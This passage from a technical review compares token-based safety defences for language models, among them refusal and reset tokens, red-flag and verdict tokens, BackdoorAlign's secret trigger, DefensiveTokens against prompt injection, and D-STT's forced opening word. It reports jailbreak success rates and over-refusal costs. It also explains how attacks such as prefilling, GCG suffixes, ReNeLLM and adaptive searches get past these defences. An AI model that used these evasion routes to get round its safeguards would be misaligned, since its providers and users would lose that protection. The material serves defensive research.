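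The contrast examples reduced over-refusal more than the tokens did. Without them, the tokens made no improvement. The low threshold was a poor tradeoff for dangerous requests, because the model already refused nearly all of them. It raised their refusal rate by half a percentage point and made the model refuse about 36 more of the 379 harmless requests.

Thresholds were more useful when each kind of refusal had its own token. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for only the two categories the model refused least reliably. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 85.6 to 93.6 percent, while refusals of contrast requests barely changed, from 11.6 to 11.9 percent. A company could use this to make a model stricter about, for example, medical advice without making it stricter overall.

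The model does not always follow the token. After a refuse token, the judge counted 1,019 refusals and 29 answers, many of which began with a disclaimer that the model had no personal opinions. After a respond token, it counted 277 answers and 46 refusals, so about one in seven of those outputs was a refusal.

Jain and colleagues assumed that users were not trying to break the model. They noted that a user who could put the respond token at the start of an answer might get around the refusal, so the service has to prevent users from entering either token. A stray character is a different problem, because the refuse token occupies the position that a trailing space disturbs. In the earlier invented example, an extra character cut the probability of a refusal opening from 95 to 12 percent. A threshold of 0.1 would still produce a refusal in that case. But if the space made the refuse token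 as unlikely as it made "one" in the GPT-2 proverb, no usable threshold would help.

### Discarding an unsafe start

Qi and colleagues' recovery training taught a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, but the user would still see the harmful part. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to generate a reset token at that point and then start a new answer. The provider's software deletes everything up to and including the token before the user sees the output. The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help make that answer safer.

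For each training prompt, the researchers needed a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe one $y^-$. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the remaining fragment $f$ to be unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning then minimised

$$L = -\log P(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, f) - \log P(y^+ \mid x)$$

The fragment appears only to the right of the bar, so this loss doesn't make the unsafe text itself more likely.

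Fine-tuning alone had little effect, and across the safety tests Gemma-2-2B reset in only 2.4 percent of answers and Llama-3-8B in 0.2 percent. Preference training then raised the rates to 60.6 percent for Gemma and 49.9 percent for Llama. It used two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the preferred answer started unsafely, reset and continued safely, while the rejected answer was unsafe and did not reset. In the second, the preferred answer was safe throughout, while the rejected answer started safely, reset and became unsafe. About 90 percent of the training data was general conversation. An even split between general and safety data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

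The baseline models in this table had the same data and training stages but no reset token. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, baseline | Llama-3-8B, reset | Gemma-2-2B, baseline | Gemma-2-2B, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Prefilled agreement | 85.0 | 2.6 | 50.4 | 11.6 |
| GCG suffix | 62.5 | 16.5 | 77.0 | 32.0 |
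| AutoDAN | 84.0 | 37.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Search that also suppresses the reset | 73.0 | 21.0 | 82.0 | 27.5 |

The reset token helped most against prefilling, where the unsafe start is plainly visible to the model. It helped least against AutoDAN, which uses a language model to rework long hand-written jailbreaks. The last row is an adaptive attack that searched for a suffix that would make a harmful answer likely while keeping the reset token unlikely at every position. It lengthened the target answer each time the model still reset, but did only a little better than GCG on Llama and a little worse on Gemma.

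Zhang and colleagues found that answers after a reset were almost always safe in their tests without attacks. Their figures show that this was not true under the AutoDAN attack. The Llama model reset on 84.5 percent of the AutoDAN prompts, but the attack succeeded on 37 percent, so the model must have reset and still written something unsafe on at least 21.5 percent. The researchers mention that a provider could return a standard refusal after every reset. That would have limited AutoDAN's success rate to at most 15.5 percent, but it would also turn every mistaken reset into a refusal.

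The models sometimes reset by mistake, discarding a safe beginning. On the harmful test prompts, users would have waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced 12 percent less usable text per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown at a similar level of safety. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. These tests don't measure how often a model resets on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where mistakes are most likely.

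The design also helps against users who repeat a harmful request. When each model answered every harmful prompt ten times with random sampling, the baseline Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66 percent of prompts, compared with 16 percent for the version with resets.

If a long answer contains one bad sentence, a full reset also discards the acceptable text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore proposes returning to any earlier point in the text and replacing only what needs to change. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the distance to go back. Both methods are harder for the model than a reset because it has to locate the problem as well as detect it.

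### A flag inside a harmful answer

If the provider can detect a harmful answer and withhold it, the model doesn't have to correct itself. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark a harmful answer with a reserved token and otherwise leave it unchanged. They argue that ordinary safety training changes the model a great deal because it has to replace the whole harmful answer with a refusal, whereas flagging the answer adds only one token.

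In each training example, they inserted the flag at a random position *i* in a harmful answer *h*. The loss has three parts:

$$L = -\alpha_1 \sum_{j=k}^{i} \log P(\text{flag} \mid x, h_{<j}) + \alpha_2 D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_3 D_{\text{harmless}}$$

The sum rewards the model for predicting the flag at every position from *k* up to *i*. The starting position *k* can be a few tokens into the answer, because a model that learns to flag immediately is mostly classifying the request. The second part is the KL divergence between the new model and the original over the text after the flag, and the third is the same divergence on harmless conversations. Both keep the new model's ordinary predictions close to the original's.

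The researchers took training requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and paired each with 32 harmful answers. They obtained these answers by removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. The training data also included 5,000 harmless examples.

When the model is in use, the provider's software monitors the flag's probability without waiting for the model to generate the flag. It treats the answer as harmful once the probability passes a threshold, which was 0.001 for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for a Mistral model. Refusal tokens use the same kind of threshold, but here the software applies it throughout the answer.

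Xhonneux and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold. By this measure, the defence almost completely protected all three models against prefilled agreement and repeated sampling with up to 16 tries. Scores on general knowledge and science questions hardly changed. Although training had used only single exchanges, the flag still worked when a harmful request came after several harmless exchanges, in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens.

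The thresholds make false alarms the main thing to check, but there is little evidence about how often false alarms occur. The harmless test set had only 159 prompts, of which 40 imitated the wording of harmful ones. A false alarm rate of one in 200 would be hard to detect in a sample this small but would affect many people on a popular service.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a comparison model whose flag always came first in the answer. Against most attacks, this fixed flag worked as well as the movable one, so the results for ordinary jailbreaks don't show that the flag needs to be movable. To test the flags against harmful fine-tuning, they stored each version of the training in a small separate set of weights, let an attacker fine-tune the original model on about 100 harmful examples, and then added the stored weights. The movable flag still identified harmful answers, with a much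 lower rate of false alarms than the fixed one.

They also removed the refusal direction at test time. On Llama, the flag still appeared, which suggests that recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate in that model. On Mistral and Phi, the attack defeated the flag as well. The training answers came from models with the same direction removed, which makes the Llama result less surprising.

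This design can't protect a model whose weights an attacker has downloaded, because the attacker can ignore the flag and keep the answer. It also depends on the service hiding the flag's probability, because an attacker who could see that probability could search for prompts that keep it low.

### A verdict after the answer

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the end of the answer. Its models finish answering and then predict one more token, either "safe" or "harm". If the token is "harm", the software replaces the entire answer with a standard refusal. Checking at the end lets the model judge the whole answer, which it can't do with a token at the start. However, the provider must hold back the answer until the check is done, so it can't show the text to the user word by word.

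The model trains on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 100 harmful requests. On the ordinary prompts, it learns to reproduce the original model's answer and end with "safe". For each harmful request, the program makes small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. It chooses the changes that push the model hardest towards both an agreeing answer and a "safe" verdict. A phrase-matching script then labels the model's answer "safe" if it contains a refusal and "harm" if it doesn't, and the model learns to end its answer with that label.

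Without the ordinary prompts, the attack success rate fell to zero, but the system also blocked every ordinary request. Leaving out the harmful part instead gave exactly the same results as having no defence.

For the main tests, the researchers ran five jailbreak programs on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat by two scoring methods, in percent:

| Attack | Phrase matching, no defence | Phrase matching, STShield | GPT-4 judge, no defence | GPT-4 judge, STShield |
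|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 12 | 50 | 0 |
| AdvPrompter | 98 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| PAIR | 18 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| TAP | 18 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 6 | 10 | 22 | 6 |

For the first two attacks, the GPT-4 judge rated far fewer answers harmful than phrase matching did, so many of the answers flagged by phrase matching were probably gibberish or useless. STShield still helped by either measure, apart from one small rise under LLM-Fuzzer, equal to two requests. Vicuna-13B remained more exposed, with its phrase-matched rate falling from 100 to 30 percent under AmpleGCG and only from 28 to 22 percent under TAP.

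Ordinary users would notice little difference. The system answered 91.4 percent of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, compared with 89.7 percent before the training. But AlpacaEval contains few harmless requests that sound harmful, so it barely tests for over-refusal. The verdict added about 0.02 seconds, because the model had already processed the text it was judging. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.30 for Vicuna and 0.18 for Llama-2, which Wang and colleagues list as the method's main limitation.

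### A secret trigger that survives fine-tuning

The model generates all the tokens described so far, but providers can instead add a token sequence to the prompt. The earliest of these designs deals with customers who fine-tune a model on harmful examples, a problem Qi and colleagues tackled by restraining changes to the first few tokens of an answer. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind STShield) adapts the backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. Its method, BackdoorAlign, trains the model to refuse harmful requests when the trigger appears.

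The customer uploads examples, and the provider adds a few harmful requests with refusals as answers. In front of the system text in each added example, the provider puts a secret trigger. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{customer}} \log P(a \mid s, u) \;-\; \sum_{\text{safety}} \log P(a \mid k, s, u)$$

where *s* is the system text, *u* the request, *a* the answer and *k* the trigger. Harmful answers occur only without the trigger and refusals only with it, so the contrast itself strengthens the link. Afterwards the provider puts the trigger in front of every conversation with the customer's model.

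Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and added only 11 safety examples. Phrase matching gave these attack success rates, in percent:

| Fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9 | 75.6 |
| With 11 safety examples, no trigger | 34.9 | 60.0 |
| With 11 safety examples and the trigger | 3.6 | 14.9 |

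Without the trigger in the prompt, the protected Llama-2 model answered 26.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 3.6 percent when the trigger was included. Adding the trigger to a model that had never trained with it made almost no difference. For Llama-2, the safety examples alone account for most of the drop from 94.9 percent, and the learned link to the trigger removed most of the remaining harmful answers. For GPT-3.5, most of the drop occurred only when the trigger was in the prompt.

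The trigger consisted of 150 random tokens, and shorter triggers worked less well. When readable system prompts of a similar kind replaced the random tokens, about twice as many harmful requests got through (7.3 and 7.6 percent). Wang and colleagues suggest that a model picks up random text as a signal more easily because it is unlike anything else in the data.

The trigger must stay secret because a customer who knew it could put it in front of their own harmful examples and train away its safety meaning. The other defences don't have this weakness. If a model repeated its system prompt to a user, the provider would need a new trigger and another round of fine-tuning.

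The method also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 examples of a real task. For conversation summaries, the attack success rate fell from 72.0 to 10.6 percent, and the summary score from 0.48 to 0.46. For database queries, the attack success rate fell from 55.6 to 6.9 percent, and the task score from 0.95 to 0.91. Over-refusal is a greater worry than these scores suggest, because the trigger came only before refusals in training, but the provider then puts it before every request. The model evidently still answers ordinary questions, but its behaviour on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is untested.

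Safety examples alone gave weak protection in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.5 on one test of harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a news classification set with 500 safety examples added. The paper's own method, which holds the model's existing safety-related tokens steady during fine-tuning, lowered the score to 1.0 but also reduced classification accuracy by 3 points. The method doesn't need a secret, but it requires control of the fine-tuning process.

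### Trained embeddings in front of the prompt

The provider can also freeze the model's weights and train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model first converts the token into. Ordinary text can only produce embeddings already in the vocabulary, so GCG is limited to searching among those. A developer with access to the model can adjust the numbers of a new embedding directly, in small steps, which is a much easier search.

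Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, used this against prompt injections planted in web pages or documents. They put five new embeddings *t* in front of the whole input and minimised

$$L(t) = -\log P(y \mid t, x)$$

by changing only *t*, about 20,000 numbers in all. The training set had some 51,000 instructions. Half were unchanged, and the other half had an injected instruction in the data that the model was supposed to ignore. For the target answers *y*, the researchers used the undefended model's own answers to the clean versions, so that the defence wouldn't alter its style. A developer who doesn't need the protection leaves the tokens out and gets exactly the original model.

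Chen and colleagues also varied the number of tokens, which gives unusually direct evidence about how much a single one can do. These are the success rates of hand-written injections on a set of 208 tasks, in percent:

| Model | No tokens | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.6 | 70.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
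| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3 | 38.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

One token was enough for the two Llama models but clearly not for Falcon or Qwen. With five tokens, the quality of ordinary answers stayed close to the original. The share that a judge preferred to an older GPT-4 model's answers rose or fell by at most 1.5 points.

The tokens were much weaker against suffixes found by search. The average attack success rate fell from 95.2 to 48.8 percent, with 24.6 percent for Llama-3.1 and 73.6 percent for Qwen. The test was demanding because the attackers knew the embeddings and searched with them in place. Retraining the Llama-3 model against injections kept the same attack's success rate below 5 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for the five tokens.

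The trained embeddings were more than a hundred times as large as those of ordinary tokens, measured by the sum of their absolute values, so no text that a user types could reproduce them. When the search started from the embedding of a space, 7.7 percent of injections succeeded, compared with 0.5 percent when it started from random numbers.

Position mattered even more than size. When the researchers trained a single token for the end of the input, right before the answer, every injection failed, but the model's preference score fell from 29.1 to 10.7. With the token at the start of the input, the score was 28.4. In a model of this kind, later tokens draw on earlier ones, so a token at the start can influence how the model reads all of the text. Chen and colleagues also suggest that tokens at the start have more control, but they reverse the mechanism, saying that these tokens can attend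 to everything after them. A token at the end acts mainly on the position where the answer begins, which is also where a stray space does harm.

These results are about injections, and Chen and colleagues say that DefensiveTokens do not apply to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a later use of the method outside its original tests, in a system that places such tokens in front of a Llama-3.1-8B model after preference training, again with the model's weights frozen.

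*You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to refusals. Its method, Single Token Alignment, trains one token placed in front of the input, which for some models means training only 4,096 numbers. The method is mainly meant to reduce over-refusal while keeping warranted refusals, by separating harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly inside the model.

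The method trains so few numbers that they can't fit much conflicting data, so it selects and weights the training examples. A strict filter first removes unclear examples, and a focal weighting then gives more influence to the difficult ones that remain. Focal weighting usually multiplies an example's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives the right answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at 90 percent counts for 0.01 of its normal weight and one at 30 percent counts for 0.49. Cases like the Python question therefore affect training much more than the phishing email, which the model already refuses.

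Yu and colleagues tested nine models on ten datasets and report a better balance of safety and helpfulness. The models included some that process images and some that reason before answering. The one-token results for DefensiveTokens make it credible that a single embedding can shift a model's behaviour this broadly, but they also suggest that the effect could vary greatly between models.

### Costs and exposure compared

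The designs differ in what the provider has to control and in what their developers measured:

| Design | Position | Secrecy | Retraining | Measured cost to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens | Start of the answer | Can be public, but users must not be able to insert them | Fine-tuning | 13.3% of look-alikes refused, 22.8% at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Reset token | Anywhere in the answer | Can be public, but users must not be able to insert or suppress it | Fine-tuning and preference training | MT-Bench up 0.44 for Llama, down 0.24 for Gemma |
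| Red-flag token | Anywhere in a harmful answer | The service must hide its probability | Fine-tuning | Almost no change on general tests |
| STShield | After the answer | The service must hold back the answer until the verdict | Fine-tuning | MT-Bench down 0.18 to 0.30 |
| BackdoorAlign | Before the system text | The trigger must stay secret | Part of the customer's own fine-tuning | Task scores down 0.02 to 0.04 |
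| DefensiveTokens | Before the whole input | Can be public | None, only new embeddings | Preference score changed by at most 1.5 points |
| Single Token Alignment | Before the input | No secret trigger | None, only one new embedding | Designed to lower over-refusal |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the designs, because only Jain and colleagues' figure comes from a sizeable set of harmless requests chosen because they resemble ones the model should refuse. The general tests in the other rows contain few such requests.

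None of these papers reports a test with a single stray character after the assistant marker, but each token's position allows a rough prediction of the effect. Refusal tokens seem the most exposed, since the space comes directly before them and their training never included it there. A reset, a red flag or a final verdict doesn't depend on the first token in the same way and, like Qi and colleagues' recovery training, could still stop a harmful list after it had begun. Tokens in front of the prompt fall somewhere in between, because they can influence how the model processes the request, but the refusal would still have to begin right after the space.

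## Forcing a token the model already links with refusal, 2025 to 2026

Chat models already open most of their refusals with "I", so a defence can use that word without the training that a reset token or a red flag needs. Gu and colleagues described such a defence, D-STT, in a 2025 paper first titled *One Trigger Token Is Enough*. The provider's software writes the first token of every answer, nearly always "I", and the model writes the rest. D-STT doesn't change the model's weights or the user's prompt. It uses the same dependence on opening tokens that Qi and colleagues had described as a weakness.

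### Choosing the token

Gu and colleagues first gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Every refusal began with "I", and 96 percent continued with "cannot fulfill". They then attacked the same model with GCG suffixes while running each of four existing defences. One adds a reminder to behave responsibly, another adds an example of a refusal, a third splits the prompt into different tokens, and the fourth, from *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), combines the predictions of two models. With each defence, at least 97.9 percent of the refusals began with "I".

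Gu and colleagues looked only at refusals, which doesn't establish their conclusion that such defences succeed because they lead the model to its usual opening. A defence that restores Llama-2's normal refusals will also restore the usual first word of those refusals, whatever the mechanism.

To set up D-STT, a developer collects 36 harmful requests covering 18 kinds of harm and has the model answer each one twice. GPT-4 checks that every answer is a proper refusal, and the model tries again if it isn't. The 72 refusals then give a frequency for each first token:

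$$P_{\text{safety}}(y) = \frac{\text{number of refusals that begin with } y}{72}$$

Llama-2 began 63 of its 72 refusals with "I", six with "As" and three with "It". Whatever the request, the software picks the first token of the answer at random, in proportion to these frequencies, and the model then generates the rest by normal decoding. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B began all their refusals with "I", so the software always starts their answers with "I".

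A sample of 72 refusals seems large enough. With 180, the share of "I" for Llama-2 rose only from 87.5 to 89.4 percent, and the average attack success rate stayed at 1 percent. Gu and colleagues also repeated the check on Qwen2.5 and got identical results, but these could hardly have differed, because both samples contained only "I" and the model then decoded greedily.

Gu and colleagues made the same count for four much larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all of them began every refusal with "I". They take this as a sign that advanced models compress a complex safety decision into one token. The count can't show that, because it measures how often a refusal begins with "I", whereas the defence depends on how often an answer that begins with "I" turns into a refusal. They tested D-STT itself on only four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

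### Why the forced token doesn't detect harm

The software puts the same token in front of a phishing email and a recipe, so the token carries no information about the request. Any distinction between them has to come from what the model writes next. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a model refuses only in answers that open with "I". Its chance of refusing a request *x* is then

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = P(\text{I} \mid x)\; P(\text{refusal} \mid x, \text{I})$$

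D-STT raises the first factor to 1 for every request and leaves the second as it was. These invented figures, in percent, show the effect on three requests:

| Request | Opens with "I" unprompted | Refuses once it has written "I" | Refusals, normal decoding | Refusals, "I" forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email, with a jailbreak | 10 | 95 | 9.5 | 95 |
| How do I fix a leaking tap? | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
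| How do I kill a Python process? | 15 | 20 | 3 | 20 |

Here the jailbreak worked by making "I" unlikely, so forcing "I" undoes nearly all of its effect. Forcing "I" hardly affects the question about the tap, but it makes the model more likely to refuse the Python question by mistake, because the model had avoided that mostly by opening with another word. If the jailbreak had also disguised the request so that the model refused only 60 percent of the time after "I", 40 percent of the attacks would still succeed.

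The second column of figures is also hard to estimate from a model's ordinary output. When a model generates "I" on its own after a harmful request, it is often already likely to refuse. The refusal rate after a forced "I" could be much lower, and only a test that forces the token can measure it.

The paper's own examples show that a reply starting with "I" can naturally go on to comply with a harmless request or a harmful one. Asked how to wrap a present neatly, Llama-2 with D-STT began "I'm glad you asked!" and gave the instructions. Vicuna received a harmful request disguised as unfinished code, began "I have enhanced the code" and filled in the harmful steps.

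This defence should be well suited to a stray space if the space works mainly by making the usual opening of a refusal unlikely, because the software would put that opening back. But the model would still have to continue from a lone space followed by "I", a sequence it has rarely seen, and might not go on to "cannot". Nobody seems to have tried the defence against this attack.

### Results against jailbreaks

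Gu and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack with 50 prompts each. The table gives the percentage success rates for six of them, without a defence and with D-STT. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction, ReNeLLM rewords the request and hides it in a writing or coding task, and GPTFuzzer produces variations on existing jailbreak templates. In refusal suppression, the attacker tells the model to avoid the wording of refusals.

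| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 10 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| AutoDAN | 88 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 18 → 0 | 66 → 20 |
| DeepInception | 100 → 6 | 10 → 8 | 84 → 38 | 86 → 18 |
| ReNeLLM | 100 → 46 | 0 → 0 | 96 → 38 | 78 → 40 |
| GPTFuzzer | 50 → 0 | 26 → 0 | 52 → 4 | 30 → 22 |
| Refusal suppression | 88 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 64 → 2 | 14 → 2 |

Under PAIR, the attack success rate fell from 88 to 6 percent for Vicuna and from 18 to 0 for Llama-2, but only from 78 to 34 for Qwen2.5. Averaged over all eight attacks, it fell from 78.5 to 8 percent for Vicuna and from about 51 to 15 for Qwen2.5. These are large effects for a change to one token with no training. The most striking result is for Vicuna under GCG, where forcing one word stopped every attack, even though GCG finds its suffixes through a long search.

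The defense fails most often against attacks that hide what the user is asking for. ReNeLLM still succeeded on 38 to 46 percent of prompts for three of the four models. *First Token Matters* (2026), which trains a token embedding for safety instead of forcing an existing word, also reports limited robustness against strong jailbreaks. It suggests that these prompts often change the model's assessment of the request before the answer begins. If so, a forced "I" can't help much, because the model no longer treats the request as one to refuse.

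Some of the zeros are weak evidence for the defense. Gu and colleagues made the GCG suffixes on Llama-2 and transferred them to the other models, because a separate search on each would have taken too much computation. Even without the defense, these suffixes never worked on Gemma-2 and worked on only five of 50 prompts on Qwen2.5.

The rates also call for some caution because they come from phrase matching, which again counts "As an" as a refusal. D-STT forces about one Llama-2 answer in twelve to begin with "As". If the answer continues with "an AI language model", the script counts it as a refusal even if the model then helps. To check for this kind of error, two people read 50 answers per model that the script had classed as harmless and found no harmful continuations.

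GPT-4's ratings are less reassuring for Gemma-2. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, D-STT lowered the average score under GPTFuzzer only from 3.60 to 2.62. The script counted 11 of the 50 answers as harmful, which gives the 22 percent in the table. Even if GPT-4 gave all 11 a score of 5, it must also have found harm in at least ten of the answers the script counted as refusals, and in nearly all of them if the harm was slight. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 22 percent.

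AED, which also adjusts the probabilities of later tokens, protected Vicuna better than D-STT did. It held the average to about 2 percent and stopped every ReNeLLM prompt. But AED took almost seven times as long per token on Llama-2, while D-STT increased the time by 2 percent. AED also let through all the ReNeLLM prompts on Qwen2.5.

### The cost to ordinary answers

On Just-Eval, a set of 800 everyday instructions, GPT-4 gave Llama-2 an average of 4.112 out of 5 without a defence and 4.052 with D-STT. Most of the loss was in the score for helpfulness, which fell from 3.989 to 3.816. Harmless requests that sound harmful and strictly formatted tasks are harder tests. The table shows the share of 250 harmless questions in the XSTest collection that each model refused, then the share of programming problems in HumanEval and arithmetic problems in GSM8K that it solved. All figures are percentages,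 without and with D-STT:

| Model | XSTest refusals | HumanEval solved | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.2 → 42.4 | 14.02 → 12.20 | 20.0 → 20.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.0 → 36.0 | 16.46 → 14.63 | 16.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 → 4.0 | 71.95 → 63.41 | 87.5 → 87.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 → 20.8 | 58.54 → 51.83 | 75.0 → 75.0 |

Gu and colleagues describe the loss on code and arithmetic as "extremely marginal". That is fair for arithmetic, at least on the 200 problems they sampled, because a model can write "I will solve this step by step" and then reason as usual. It isn't fair for programming. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, Qwen2.5 solved 14 fewer and Gemma-2 solved 11 fewer. All four models solved between 11 and 13 percent fewer problems than before, which is too consistent to put down to chance.

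The programming losses were also measured after the answers had been repaired. HumanEval runs each answer as code, so an answer opening with "I" would fail automatically. Gu and colleagues tried two separate repairs, deleting the introductory sentence and keeping only the text inside the code block, and both gave the same scores. The forced opening must therefore have led to worse code in some cases, or to answers that the repair couldn't handle. A program that expects only structured data, such as a JSON object, would need a similar repair.

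On XSTest, D-STT made Gemma-2 refuse 52 of the 250 harmless questions, up from 30. The other models changed much less, but Llama-2 was already refusing over 40 percent. On another set of 100 harmless requests, refusals rose by at most two. These results match the Python example fairly well. Forcing "I" adds few refusals on plainly harmless requests and more on requests that are hard for the model to distinguish from harmful ones, though the effect varies widely between models.

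Forcing more than the first token of a refusal lowers usability for little or no gain in safety. On Llama-2, fixing the first two tokens gave the same harm score as fixing one, but usability on Just-Eval fell by about 11 percent. Fixing four tokens improved the harm score by about 3 percent and lowered usability by 23.5 percent. It's perhaps surprising that usability didn't fall further, since the method made Llama-2 open its answers to harmless questions with wording such as "I cannot fulfill". Usability was still about 3.65 out of 5 with two tokens and 3.15 with four, so Llama-2 must often have gone on to give a useful answer. This is good for ordinary users, but it also means that a model can begin with several words of refusal and still not refuse.

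### Attackers who expect the word "I"

An attacker who knows about D-STT knows the first token and can target the second. Gu and colleagues first tried an instruction telling the model not to use the words that normally follow "I" in its refusals. It got harmful answers from Vicuna on 32 percent of requests without a defence and on none with D-STT. Llama-2 gave no harmful answers in either case.

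They then adapted GCG. Knowing that the answer would begin with "I", they searched for suffixes that would make the model continue with "am happy to help". The attack success rate was zero on all four models. In the example they print, Llama-2 wrote that it was happy to help, as the search intended, but then explained that it couldn't and suggested concerts in Scotland.

This test is much weaker than the zero success rates make it seem. The attack covered only 20 requests, and zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. Gu and colleagues also optimised the suffixes only on Llama-2, so they tested the other three models with transferred suffixes. Ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama-2 already had little or no effect on two of those three models without any defence.

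The target phrase was also a poor choice. Unlike the openings Zou and colleagues used, it didn't repeat the harmful request, so Llama-2 could agree politely and then do something else. A fairer adaptive attack would aim for something like "I am happy to help. Here is a phishing email" and run the search separately on each defended model. Gu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that "Sure" is much better than "I" at overriding a model's safety training, but their test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

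### Is it the word or just the interruption?

Forcing any first token would disrupt an attack that depends on the answer opening with "Sure". To find out how much of the benefit is specific to refusal words, Gu and colleagues ran D-STT with "Hi" as the forced token. These are the attack success rates under PAIR, in percent:

| First token | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 88 | 18 |
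| "Hi" | 46 | 18 |
| Drawn from the model's refusals | 6 | 0 |

On Llama-2, "Hi" made no difference and the refusal tokens blocked every attack, which is good evidence that the choice of word matters. The result for Vicuna is more mixed. Gu and colleagues call the protection from "Hi" marginal, but it lowered the attack success rate by 42 points, about half the reduction D-STT achieved. PAIR prompts often ask the model to begin with an agreeing phrase, so a greeting may help by taking that phrase's place.

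They conclude that the refusal token activates a safety state inside the model. The control doesn't show this, since they measured only the answers. "I" might work simply because many refusals start with it and few sets of instructions do. Measuring activations along Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction would test the claim directly. If "I" does activate a safety state, activations after a forced "I" should point further along that direction than activations after "Hi", for the same harmful request.

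### Letting a second model choose the opening

*SafeDecoding* dates from a year before D-STT and intervenes at almost the same point, but its choice of token depends on the request. Xu and colleagues collected refusals to 36 harmful requests, a procedure that Gu and colleagues later borrowed, and used them to fine-tune a small set of extra weights. The original model with these weights becomes an "expert" that refuses more readily. For the first two tokens of an answer, the software runs both versions. It goes down their two ranked lists of likely tokens until they have at least five in common, and scores each shared token by

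$$P(y) = p(y) + \alpha\,\big(p'(y) - p(y)\big)$$

where *p* is the original model's probability, *p'* is the expert's and $\alpha$ is 3. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. From the third token on, the original model continues alone.

A made-up example shows how this differs from forcing a word. Suppose that after a jailbreak the original model gives "Sure" 80 percent and "I" 5 percent, while the expert gives "Sure" 10 and "I" 85. The formula scores "Sure" at −1.3 and "I" at 2.45, so the answer opens with "I". For the question about the leaking tap, suppose that the original model gives "To" 60 percent and "I" 10, while the expert gives "To" 55 and "I" 20. "To" scores 0.45 and "I" scores 0.40, so the answer still opens with "To", as it would without the defence. But the lead of "To" over "I" shrinks from 0.50 in the original model to 0.05, because the formula triples every disagreement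 between the two models. An expert that is only slightly too cautious could therefore turn some harmless answers into refusals.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 4 percent under GCG, from 88 to 4 percent under PAIR, and from 100 to 0 percent under DeepInception. MT-Bench scores fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama-2, and Llama-2's average Just-Eval score fell from 4.445 to 4.320. Answers took 3 to 7 percent longer.

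The method did worse in Gu and colleagues' comparison. It lowered Llama-2's Just-Eval score from 4.112 to 3.562, a loss of 13 percent, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a loss of 3 percent. The ReNeLLM attack, which the 2024 tests did not include, still worked on 98 percent of prompts to Vicuna. On Gemma-2, the method often made the model end its answer before producing any text. Because results for the same method on the same benchmark differ this much, small differences between defences, including D-STT's own loss of 0.06 points, may not mean much.

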